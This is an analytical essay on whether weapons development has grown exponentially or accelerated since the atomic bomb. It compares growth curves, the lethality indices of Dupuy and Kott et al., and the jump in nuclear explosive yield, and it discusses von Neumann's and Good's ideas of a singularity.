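# Has weapons development stayed exponential since the atomic bomb?

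## What it would mean for weapons to improve exponentially

For several centuries, each generation's best weapons shot farther, fired faster or exploded with more force than the last, and the gains seemed to come at shorter and shorter intervals. Then, in August 1945, the United States destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. Many writers have since treated the atomic bomb as proof that technology in general keeps speeding up and is heading for a technological singularity, a supposed point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs become unpredictable and cannot go on as before.

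Testing that claim requires a measure of performance, which is a single quantity, such as speed or explosive yield (the energy an explosion releases, usually given in tons of TNT), that can be compared across successive weapons. Plotting these figures against their dates then shows the shape of the curve.

### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. If it starts at Q₀ and grows by a fraction g a year, it stands at Q₀ × (1 + g)^t after t years. The time it takes to double never changes:

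doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For small rates a rule of thumb does nearly as well: divide 70 by the percentage. Growth of 7% a year means a doubling in about ten years, and 1% a year means a doubling in about seventy. With only two measurements, Q₁ and Q₂, taken some number of years apart, the formula becomes:

doubling time = years between them × ln 2 / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

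Particle accelerators are a clear example. According to Platt's *The Step to Man* (1965), physicists could accelerate atomic particles to about 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s, and by the mid-1960s they were building a machine to reach 50 billion. That is a 100,000-fold increase in 35 years, or tenfold every seven years, and the formula gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then almost vertical. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) describes a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity that climbs very gently until about 1750 and then shoots almost straight up. Anything that grows by a constant percentage looks much like this if the chart covers enough time, and the sharp turn always seems to come near the right-hand edge, whatever year the chart ends in. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion.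 Each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Where a smaller figure is better, as with price or the distance by which a missile misses, steady improvement is a straight line sloping down, and the same formula gives a halving time.

Growth is superexponential when the yearly percentage increase itself rises, so that the line on the logarithmic scale bends upward. World population grew this way for most of history. Platt quotes a doubling time of 30,000 years for Paleolithic people and 30 or 40 years for his own day.

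Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so when the quantity doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The formula is Q = C / (D − t), where C is a constant and D is a fixed date. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. If D is a hundred years off, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12½, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The quantity therefore becomes infinite at D, which mathematicians call a singularity, whereas an exponential stays finite on every date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population in the journal *Science*, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since dropped below 1%, which leaves the world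 with a little over 8 billion people as the date arrives.

The remaining shape is the S-curve, or logistic growth. Platt illustrates it with a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation until it starts to run out of food. If K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate without one, the actual growth rate at level Q is r × (1 − Q/K). Far below the ceiling, the term in brackets is almost 1, so growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate is half of r. On a logarithmic scale, the line starts out straight, then bends and goes flat.

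An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart at the start. For example, both curves could begin at 1, with a ceiling of 100 for the S-curve and time measured in doublings of the exponential.

| Doublings | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After three doublings, the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 6%, and nobody knows the killing power of an eighteenth-century musket that precisely. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the gap is less than 1%. The early part of a series can therefore give a decent estimate of the growth rate but almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. By seven doublings the difference is plain, but the S-curve is already more than halfway to its ceiling. The slowdown is also easy to miss while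 it is happening, because the absolute yearly gain keeps growing until the S-curve passes 50, between the sixth and seventh doubling, even though the percentage gain has been falling since the beginning.

Platt's predictions show how hard it is to tell when an exponential trend will slow. He thought many of the exponential trends of 1965 were about to level off, and he doubted that accelerators would gain another factor of 100,000 in the next 35 years, because they were becoming too expensive. He was right about accelerators. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reaches about 7 trillion electron volts per beam, some 140 times the figure in his article, and accelerators did not reach that energy until this century. He reasoned similarly about computers, whose speed and capacity had also grown by a factor of roughly 100,000 in about twenty years. He thought they were no longer very far from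 the limit set by the speed of light. But more than four decades later Nordmann, a critic of extrapolation, still described computing power as doubling every 18 to 24 months. Both series had grown by about the same factor when Platt looked at them, and he could not have told from the data up to 1965 which one was about to slow.

Two data points can't establish that growth is exponential, because both an exponential curve and an S-curve can fit any two rising points. Nordmann gives the example of a device for sending signals from the brain to a computer, which went from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts projected that it would match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the projection ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit, a limit the two figures don't show.

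A discontinuity is a single jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been doubling every ten years and then suddenly rises a thousandfold, the jump amounts to about ten doublings, or a century of progress at the old rate. The explosive power of bombs made a jump of this sort in 1945. After such a jump, growth may continue at the old rate, speed up or stop, and only later data can show which. The atomic bomb alone is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, however large the jump was.

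### Performance, novelty and delay

People who say that weapons are developing faster may mean that the best weapon improves more quickly on some measure of performance, that new kinds of weapon appear more often, or that less time passes between an invention and its use in war. Development can speed up by one of these measures while slowing down by another.

Performance is the easiest to test because it yields a dated series of figures. But a list of records can never go down, so a decline would appear only as a flat stretch. The choice of quantity also matters a good deal, because engineers who have stopped making an aircraft faster may still be making it cheaper.

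Counting new kinds of weapon is a much less reliable measure. Nordmann argues that his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, lived through more important inventions than he has, among them electric light, the car, the aeroplane, antibiotics, the computer and the atomic bomb. He was born in 1956 and credits his own lifetime mainly with computing. One reader replied by listing dozens of inventions since about 1957, from hand-held calculators to unmanned military aircraft. Neither list settles the question, because there is no rule for how large a novelty must be to count as one invention. A historian who counts the hydrogen bomb as a new kind of weapon will find a faster pace in the 1950s than one who counts it as a much bigger atomic bomb.

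The delay from invention to use looks more objective, and for the atomic bomb it was short. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir by a mathematician who worked on the project, places the discovery of nuclear fission just before the outbreak of the Second World War and the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery and 32 months after the chain reaction. But the length of the delay depends on which discovery is counted as the start. Measured from Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896, it was 49 years. The delay also depends heavily on how much a government spends to shorten it, and few inventions have had a wartime programme as large as the atomic bomb's.

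### Still exponential, or still accelerating?

Writers often confuse "still exponential" with "still accelerating". Growth is exponential if its percentage rate is constant, and it is accelerating, in the sense that matters for a singularity, if that rate is rising. If a weapon's power doubled in fifty years, then in twenty-five, then in ten, and kept doubling every ten years after that, its growth would be exponential but no longer accelerating. If the doubling time then lengthened to seventy years and stayed there, growth would again be exponential, but far slower. So a finding that some series has "stayed exponential" since 1945 would not show whether weapons development had sped up or slowed down.

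People confused exponential growth with acceleration before the bomb. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams, amazed by steam, electricity and the recent discovery of radioactivity, proposed a "law of acceleration". Allen (1952), in *The Big Change*, quotes his evidence that the world's coal output, counted as useful power, had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Those six doublings make a 64-fold increase, including a factor of three or four from burning each ton more efficiently. The growth rate was constant, at about 7% a year for sixty years. The amount of power added each decade kept growing, but the percentage did not, so Adams's coal figures show exponential growth but not acceleration in the stricter sense of a rising growth rate.

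In 1946, the American sociologist Hornell Hart placed the atomic bomb on a curve of accelerating destructive reach in his article "Technological Acceleration and the Atomic Bomb", published in the *American Sociological Review*. On that view, Hiroshima was part of a trend that had been steepening for a long time. Even if the curve was accurate up to 1945, it could not keep rising if reach means distance, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface. In 1957 a Soviet rocket put the first satellite into orbit, and a rocket that can reach orbit can in principle reach any point on the ground, which leaves no farther target on Earth.

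### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word entered this debate through John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped build the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, brought him in as a consultant late in 1943. The designers had to bring enough uranium or plutonium together to sustain a chain reaction. If the pieces came together too slowly, the reaction would start early and produce a feeble explosion that left most of the material unused. Early in 1944, by Ulam's account, von Neumann, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller were the first to see the advantages of implosion, the method later used in the Nagasaki bomb. In an implosion, a shell of high explosive drives the material inward from all sides. Von Neumann worked out that the pressure would be high enough to compress the material considerably. The push had to be symmetrical, so the explosive had to go off at many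 points at once. He and James Tuck suggested adding explosive "lenses", shaped charges that merge the separate blast waves into a single one closing on the centre.

In the same memoir, Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. He writes that humanity seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in its history, beyond which life could not go on in its familiar form. Almost every later use of the word goes back to this sentence, which is weak support because it is Ulam's undated paraphrase, gives no argument, and describes only how things seemed. The term may be more exact than it looks, since both men were mathematicians. They would have called the point where a hyperbola runs off to infinity a pole. However close one gets to an essential singularity, the function still comes near every possible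 value, so knowing that the point is close doesn't help predict the value. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the term this way, but if he did, he was talking about unpredictability more than speed.

He says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were remarkably accurate, but that von Neumann was wrong to think, after the war, that another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately.

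Von Neumann published his own version of the worry in 1955, in Fortune's *Can We Survive Technology?* He argued that industry had been able to expand safely since the mid-eighteenth century because there was always more territory to expand into, but that this room ran out in the first half of the twentieth century. He was explicit that the limit applied to the margin of safety and that technical progress itself had met no limit. Ordinary growth on a planet of fixed size is enough to cause this kind of crisis, so his argument doesn't require growth to be superexponential or become infinite.

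The other meaning comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage that made the paper famous, quoted on organism.earth, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

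Von Neumann's remark describes how history seems to be going. Good supplies a mechanism, in which machines design better machines, but his argument doesn't determine the shape of the curve. If each generation of machines takes half as long to design as the last and brings the same proportional gain, growth is hyperbolic. If each takes equally long, with the same gain, growth is exponential. If each step is harder than the one before, growth may follow an S-curve. Ray Kurzweil later went further, claiming in his "law of accelerating returns" that technology as a whole advances at a rising rate.

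Weapons have no such loop, or at most an indirect one, because a bomb doesn't help design the next bomb. Computers do, and work on the bomb helped bring them about. The calculations at Los Alamos became too large for desk calculators, and Ulam thinks this gave von Neumann the final push to work on electronic computing, which was then used to design thermonuclear weapons. Von Neumann once told him that a single thermonuclear calculation would probably take more steps of arithmetic than humanity had ever performed, but they then realized that the world's schoolchildren did more multiplications than that in a few years.

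Platt, writing at about the same time as Good, drew the opposite lesson from the bomb. His article, published in *Science* on 6 August 1965, twenty years to the day after Hiroshima, treated the era of acceleration as a passing stage, like adolescence. By his figures, bombs had grown a millionfold in about a decade, or doubled every six months, but he expected them to stop growing. The largest already destroyed ground less efficiently than several smaller ones. He wrote that we could build bigger ones "if we want to," but he saw no military purpose that needed them. He expected military usefulness to limit the size of bombs well before physics did.

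## Lethality indices from the bow to the tank

Speed, range and explosive yield each suit only some weapons; a longbow, for example, has no explosive yield. Comparing eight centuries of weapons on one chart therefore requires a lethality index, which combines rate of fire, range, accuracy and other traits into a single score for a weapon's capacity to kill. The shape of the resulting curve can depend as much on the weight given to each trait as on the weapons themselves.

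### Dupuy's index

The US Army paid for one such index, which appeared in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel, directed the organization (HERO for short) and wrote the part on numbers himself. He wanted to compare what weapons could do under ideal conditions, so he left out terrain, morale, training and supply. For most weapons he multiplied six factors:

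index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 + √(range in yards / 1,000), so each extra yard adds less than the one before. To estimate targets per strike, Dupuy imagined a dense mass of soldiers, each occupying four square feet. An archer with a longbow shoots 100 arrows an hour. Each arrow can hit one man, and three hits in ten disable. A range of 250 yards gives a range factor of 1.5, and Dupuy put accuracy at 0.8 and reliability at 0.95. The product is 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 34.

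For tanks and aircraft, he added up the scores of all the weapons on board and multiplied the sum by the square root of the speed in miles per hour. He then added the score of the most powerful weapon that the tank or aircraft had at least an even chance of surviving. For a 20-kiloton atomic bomb, he calculated how many men would fit in a circle with a radius of a mile and a half if each took up four square feet.

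| Weapon | Dupuy's index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (early handgun) | 10 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 |
| Springfield rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| First World War tank | 68,300 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| 105 mm howitzer | 644,000 |
| V-2 ballistic missile | 861,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2,203,000 |
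| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton atomic bomb | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton bomb | 661,500,000 |

On this scale the first reliable handguns were a step backwards, and the flintlock of the eighteenth century was only about 40% better than the medieval longbow. Growth was faster from the rifle of about 1850 to the Springfield of 1903, with the score rising 3% a year and doubling every 23 years. Field guns improved slightly faster still, by about 3.4% a year from a French 12-pounder of the 1760s, which scores 3,970, to the 75 mm gun of 1897. Most of that gain came in one step, when high-explosive shells replaced solid shot and the number of targets per round went from 12 to 675.

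Growth within these kinds of weapon slowed well before 1945. It was about 1.5% a year from the 75 mm gun to the 105 mm howitzer that the US Army adopted in 1941, and the machine gun improved by only 41% between the two world wars. The record kept rising because tanks and fighter-bombers, which scored less than field guns in the First World War, had overtaken them by the Second. Between the wars, the tank's score rose 32-fold and the fighter-bomber's 13-fold.

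A tank needs a crew, a workshop and a lot of fuel, though, so comparing one tank with one rifleman exaggerates the gain. Dupuy also calculated the total for a typical force of 100,000 men with all its weapons, which is a fairer comparison. He got 5.5 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 14.3 million for the American Civil War, 232.8 million for the First World War and 1,280.5 million for the Second. If 1810, 1863, 1918 and 1944 stand for the four wars, growth was 1.8% a year in the first interval, 5.2% in the second and 6.8% in the third. The doubling time fell from 38 years to less than 11. This superexponential growth is the best evidence in these indices that weapons development was accelerating before the atomic bomb.

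The evidence depends on Dupuy's scores, which he acknowledged were rough. He set the constant in the range factor "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively", and several accuracy figures are guesses. The results also depend heavily on his rules for tanks. In his calculation, the 265 tanks in a Second World War corps supply nearly half of its total score, while its 30,738 riflemen supply about 2%. If he had multiplied by a factor that rises more slowly than the square root of speed, the last interval would show a much smaller increase.

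The index is a poor guide to the size of the jump in 1945. The atomic bomb scores only 16 times as much as a fighter-bomber, and adding one such bomb to a Second World War corps would raise the corps's total by less than 4%. The bomb scores so low because Dupuy counted a full hour of firing and the range for a howitzer, but only one explosion and no range for the bomb. A like-for-like comparison would put both kinds of explosive on the same missile. By Dupuy's figures, a V-2 with its ordinary warhead covered 282,000 square feet, and a 20-kiloton burst covers about 194 million, or 689 times as much. The jump was therefore somewhere between 16-fold and 689-fold, depending on the method of comparison.

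### Twenty years to learn a new weapon

Dupuy's colleagues also looked at how long armies took to use new weapons effectively. In the main volume of the study, HERO listed 18 major advances in lethality, from the long Macedonian pike of the fourth century BC to the atomic bomb. Ten of the 18 date from the 1840s or later, and they cluster in the 1840s, the years from 1883 to the mid-1890s, 1916–17 and 1944–45.

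HERO distinguished three stages: someone builds a working prototype, an army adopts the weapon, and the army assimilates it. Assimilation means that tactics, organization and doctrine make full use of the weapon. The signs of assimilation are that commanders use it confidently alongside other weapons, can attack with it as well as defend, can cope with countermeasures, and lose far fewer of their own men.

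In favourable conditions, a new weapon took about 20 years, or one generation, to go from first adoption to full assimilation. HERO found that this lag had hardly changed in a century, although new weapons were arriving faster and faster. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but German armoured divisions did not show what tanks could do until 1939–40. The machine gun and the high-explosive shell date from the 1880s and 1890s, but HERO credits the German infantry teams of 1918 with the first tactics that fully assimilated them. Part of the explanation is that officers who had learned their trade with the old weapon in the last war had to retire before others could rebuild an army around the new one.

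Invention did seem to be speeding up. HERO counts at least 400 years from the first breech-loading cannon to a safe and practical one, but 108 years from a tiny model aircraft in 1795 to the Wright brothers' flight, and 14 more to the fighter-bomber. So by 1964 there was already a case that the delay in developing inventions had shrunk, while another kind of delay had not.

The 20-year figure is somewhat suspect. HERO admitted that it is hard to say exactly when an army has finished assimilating a weapon, and the rule applies only where there was competent leadership, a coordinated national effort and a chance to experiment in battle. Because of that last condition, the constant lag may partly reflect the time between wars. The First World War ended 21 years before the Second began, so no army could have proved its mastery of the tank in a major war any sooner.

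### Small arms since 1200

A more recent index covers fewer kinds of weapon over a longer period. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), of the US Army's research laboratory, gathered data on more than 120 weapons that a single foot soldier carries as his main arm, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. Most of the weapons are Western European or American. For each one, they recorded the projectile's mass and muzzle velocity (its speed as it leaves the weapon), the maximum effective range and the maximum rate of fire.

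Neither these traits nor the energy of the projectile follows a smooth curve. From their figures, a ball from the Brown Bess, the British musket of 1722, left the barrel with about 3,350 joules, while a bullet from the M27, an assault rifle of 2008, leaves with about 1,660.

Kott and colleagues therefore looked for a combination of the four traits that would follow a regular curve. They raised each trait to some power, multiplied the results and called the product a "figure of regularity". Using least-squares fitting, they chose the powers and the curve together so that the points lay as close to the curve as possible. They repeated this for five possible shapes of growth.

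| Assumed growth | R² | BIC | Power of range | Power of rate of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.942 | −303 | 1.81 | 0.02 |
| Growth rate rises in a straight line | 0.955 | −326 | 2.35 | 0.39 |
| Growth rate rises as a square | 0.950 | −315 | 2.70 | 0.92 |
| Growth rate itself grows exponentially | 0.955 | −318 | 2.20 | 0.37 |
| Two exponentials, with a break in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 1.64 | 0.65 |

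R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes extra parameters, and lower is better. Kott and colleagues preferred the second model, which is superexponential. Its score, in powers of ten, is:

log score = −5.96 + 2 log V + 2.35 log D + 0.61 log M + 0.39 log R

V is muzzle velocity in metres per second, D is effective range in metres, M is projectile mass in kilograms and R is rounds per minute. The fitted curve is:

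log score = 1.0 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

The Berdan, a Russian rifle of 1870, fired a 19.8-gram bullet at 437 metres per second, had an effective range of 270 metres and managed seven shots a minute. The terms come to −5.96 + 5.28 + 5.71 − 1.04 + 0.33, or about 4.3, and the curve for 1870 stands at 4.7. The same sum for other weapons in their sample data gives:

| Weapon | Year | Score (log) | Fitted curve (log) |
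|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Handgonne (hand cannon) | 1350 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

One unit is a factor of ten, so the Berdan and the M27 both fall below the curve by a factor of more than two. That gap is modest on a scale that spans five powers of ten, but it is larger when measured in years. The curve had already reached the Berdan's score by 1834 and the M27's by 1981.

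From the Berdan to the M27, the score rose about 52-fold in 138 years, or 2.9% a year. Higher muzzle velocity raised it by a factor of 4.2, longer range by 5.3 and a faster rate of fire by 6.0, while the lighter bullet reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The rates of fire overstate the M27's advantage, because the Berdan's seven rounds a minute is what a soldier could actually manage with a single-shot rifle, while the M27's 700 is the speed of its mechanism, which would empty a 30-round magazine in under three seconds. At 70 rounds a minute, the M27's score would fall by a factor of about 2.5, or 0.39 on a base-10 log scale.

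#### How much the fit proves

The main weakness is that the exponents have no independent justification. The fitting procedure chose them to make the curve regular, so the regularity is partly a product of the fitting. All four traits changed a great deal over 800 years, and with three free exponents a computer can bring their product close to many smooth curves. In the first table, for example, rate of fire hardly matters if growth is exponential (an exponent of 0.02) but matters a lot if the growth rate rises as a square (0.92). The R² values also describe different points, because each weapon's score changes from model to model. The gap between 0.942 and 0.955 is therefore very weak evidence against plain exponential growth. Kott and colleagues rejected the exponential mainly because it gave rate of fire almost no weight, which is hard to reconcile with gunsmiths' efforts to raise it.

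Reasonable people can weight range and rate of fire very differently. For Kott and colleagues, doubling a weapon's range multiplies its score by 5.1, and doubling its rate of fire adds 31%. In Dupuy's formula, doubling the range from 250 to 500 yards adds 14%, and doubling the rate of fire doubles the score.

Kott and colleagues left open whether their figure measures performance, and warned that a designer can't make a better gun merely by raising the figure. Kott has also applied the approach to mobile direct-fire systems in general, which include both archers and tanks.

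Even if the scores are sound, the preferred curve offers little support for a singularity. Its growth rate rose only from 2.7% a year in 1900 to 2.9% in 1945 and 3.2% in 2018, and the curve stays finite at every date. The model with a break in 1832 does better on both R² and BIC. It does worse at forecasting, but two of the three forecasting tests used only data up to 1800, from which nobody could have predicted the break. In that model, growth has been exponential at a constant rate since 1832.

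#### Rifles after 1945

The most recent weapons fit the curve badly. The best infantry weapon in Kott and colleagues' data set scores 6.18, a level the curve passed in about 1991. By 2018 the curve had climbed to 6.53. Muzzle velocity, which is squared in the formula, has stayed between about 800 and 1,000 metres per second for a hundred years, so it can have contributed at most a factor of 1.6 over that period.

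The German Sturmgewehr 44, the first assault rifle in wide use, gives a rough check. By commonly published figures, it fired an 8.1-gram bullet at 685 metres per second and 500 to 600 rounds a minute, with an effective range of 600 metres for single shots and 300 on automatic. At 600 metres it scores 6.0, the same as the M27 more than sixty years later. At 300 metres it scores 5.3, which would mean growth of about 2.6% a year since. The 600-metre comparison, which shows no growth, is fairer because the M27's range of 550 metres is also for aimed single shots. Two rifles are too few to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the shortfall at the end of the curve.

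Kott and colleagues forecast a score of 6.97 for 2050, up from 6.18. That requires a sixfold improvement in about three decades, or roughly 6% a year, which is twice the pace of their own curve. Most of the gain would come from computerized sights that help the soldier aim, which might extend effective range by 70% and so add 0.54 to the score. A heavier bullet would add 0.16 and a 10% increase in muzzle velocity 0.08, so the gun itself would change rather little.

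### A 60-million-fold rise

Charts that run from small arms to nuclear warheads show much bigger numbers. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, plotted a "coefficient of lethality" for the most representative weapons of the past 150 years on a logarithmic scale. His essay argues for a Hippocratic oath for scientists and uses the chart to show how much science has increased destructive power. He puts the rise at 60-million-fold in a century, or 600,000 per year.

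The second figure is an arithmetic mistake. It divides 60 million by 100, as if lethality grew by the same amount every year. Growth of this kind compounds, so the yearly factor is the hundredth root of 60 million, or about 1.196. Lethality on this measure grew by just under 20% a year, doubling every 3.9 years. That is still six or seven times the rate for rifles.

Dupuy's figures give a rough estimate of how much of the 60-million-fold rise happened in 1945, although his scale and Lemarchand's may differ. If the atomic bomb raised lethality 16-fold, it accounts for 1.2 of the rise's 7.8 powers of ten, and growth over the rest of the century averaged about 16% a year. If it raised lethality 689-fold, as fitting a new warhead to the same missile would, it accounts for 2.8, and the rest averaged 12%. Including the megaton bombs of the 1950s brings the nuclear increase to about four powers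 of ten, half of the total, in a single decade, and lowers the average for the remaining years to about 9% a year.

Even 9% is nearly three times the rate at which rifles and field guns improved in Dupuy's tables. Tanks and fighter-bombers improved faster, at roughly 13% and 10% a year, but his figures for them cover less than thirty years. Over a whole century, much of the growth comes from switching to different kinds of weapons partway along the curve. A chart that starts with a weapon one man can carry and ends with one that needs a missile and a national industry measures the growing size of the largest weapon as well as technological progress. Hornell Hart's curve of destructive reach had the same problem.

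### Why deadlier weapons did not kill a larger share of soldiers

Soldiers spread out in battle, but lethality indices assume that targets stand still, and Dupuy's also assumes that they stand shoulder to shoulder. HERO estimated the area that a force of 100,000 men occupied in battle, using eight battles each for the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War, and an army officer's published estimates for the world wars.

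| War | Index of 100,000 men (millions) | Area (square miles) | Index per square mile (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8.05 | 0.68 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 1.39 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 1.66 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 0.74 |

Between Napoleon's time and 1944, the lethality index rose 233-fold and the area 215-fold, so lethality per square mile was almost the same at the end as at the start. By then each soldier had about 45,000 square metres of ground, some 120,000 times the four square feet in Dupuy's formula.

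Armies were slow to adapt in the two middle wars, and the lethality per square mile was about twice as high as in the Napoleonic Wars. Both wars were notorious for bloody frontal attacks. On the first day of the Battle of the Somme in 1916, British infantry walked forward upright in straight lines, and the army lost 60,000 men killed, wounded or captured. One division lost more than 5,000 of its 8,500 attacking soldiers in two hours. Dupuy concluded that a force should occupy at least as many square miles as its index in millions. The close match in the table is suggestive, but it is based on four points and on scores that he partly guessed.

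Casualty figures broadly fit the usual summary that losses fell as weapons improved, though they are messier than it suggests. HERO puts the number of American soldiers killed in action per 1,000 men per year at 21.3 for the Union army in the Civil War, 12.0 in the First World War and 9.0 in the Second. The decline is real, but it overstates the change at the front because a much larger share of a modern army drives trucks and runs depots far from the enemy.

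The share of an army lost in a battle shows no steady fall after 1800. Defeated armies lost about 40% of their men killed and wounded in the sixteenth century, 20% in the Napoleonic Wars and 14% in the American Civil War. The figures for the Russo-Turkish and Russo-Japanese wars were close to 14%. HERO's figures for the world wars are higher, at 20.5% and 18%, but they measure losses in a single day among heavily engaged American units at the height of an offensive. The earlier figures cover whole armies in whole battles, so the two sets can't be read as one trend. HERO's firmest comparison is between Napoleonic and Civil War battles. The force index had grown 2.6-fold, yet the average percentage of casualties was almost identical, because longer-range rifles kept the two sides farther apart.

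Engagement distances have also kept growing, which Kott and colleagues, citing Christopher Lawrence's *War by Numbers* (2017), attribute to the same wish to spare one's own troops. A better weapon therefore pushes both sides to fight from farther away and with fewer men per square mile, which cancels much of its advantage. Armies in the field could adapt this way for a century and a half, but the atomic bomb's first targets were cities, whose residents could not.

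## The explosive yield of nuclear weapons

The jump in 1945 was far bigger when measured by energy than by the lethality indices. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT that release as much energy as one kilogram of the explosive. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, part of a search for sudden jumps in technology by the research group AI Impacts, tracks this rating from gunpowder, around the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene in 1942, the strongest explosive before the atomic bomb. On that trend, explosives would have taken about 7,000 more years to match Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb.

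The calculation can be reproduced with commonly published ratings. Gunpowder is about half as strong as TNT and hexanitrobenzene about 1.8 times as strong, so explosives became 3.6 times as strong in 1,142 years, doubling roughly every 620 years. Fat Man weighed 4,700 kilograms and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, so it was about 4,300 times as strong as TNT per kilogram. That is a little over 11 doublings above hexanitrobenzene, which would have taken about 7,000 years at the earlier rate.

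The exact number of years means little. When AI Impacts tried a straight-line trend, or an exponential one that left out gunpowder, the jump came to over 3,000 years of progress. The comparison also understates the bomb's advance, because Fat Man's weight includes the casing and machinery, while the chemical ratings are for bare explosive. Counting only the bomb's 6.2 kilograms of plutonium would raise the jump to nearly 13,000 years. The figure is large partly because chemists had achieved so little in a thousand years, and the slower the old trend, the more years of progress any jump represents. The jump is still enormous in all of these calculations.

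Cost per ton of explosive power showed no clear gain at all. The estimates below are in 2014 dollars.

| Year | Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 |
| 1920 | TNT | $10,500 |
| 1946 | Atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| 1946 | Atomic bomb, including development | $111,000 |
| 2013 | US plan for 3,000 nuclear weapons | $400 |

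These figures are rough. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission guessed that the bomb cost about $25 million. The $111,000 is based on the cost of the whole wartime project, divided among the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. The chemical prices cover only the raw explosive, so a finished TNT bomb would have cost more. If the last row is right, the cost per ton has since halved about every 12 years. But some of those 3,000 weapons may be refurbished old ones, and the estimate assumes a yield of only 50 kilotons each. A bomb with ten times the yield would probably not cost ten times as much, so the cost per ton depends a good deal on the yield.

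As Grace pointed out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), delivering an atomic bomb takes one aircraft, while delivering the same energy in small bombs takes a great many, and aircraft and crews cost far more than the bombs. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues estimated in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), an early study of nuclear strategy, that destroying Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken at least 500 flights. The cost of destroying a city therefore probably fell abruptly in 1945, even though the cost of a ton of explosive power did not.

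Grace considered whether the flat cost fits a general theory of smooth progress. If people start a project as soon as it is barely worth the money, a new technology can bring a sudden jump in power but never a sudden drop in cost. She found that the atomic bomb's history doesn't fit this theory, although its cost seems to. A few years before the bomb, even most physicists thought it was impossible, so nobody had rejected the project as too expensive.

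### Why the first atomic bombs were already so strong

Nuclear explosives release more energy per kilogram than chemical ones because they rearrange atomic nuclei, which are held together by much stronger forces than the electron bonds between atoms. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compared the energy stored in a kilogram of various materials. Gunpowder holds about 3 megajoules and TNT 4.6. Petrol holds 44, partly because it burns with oxygen from the air, while TNT contains its own. Compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in her list, holds 142. The next highest entry is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, whose decay releases about 580,000 megajoules. The fission of uranium releases about 80 million.

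Tritium releases more than 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, and no material falls between them. Steady improvements to chemical explosives could not have closed that gap.

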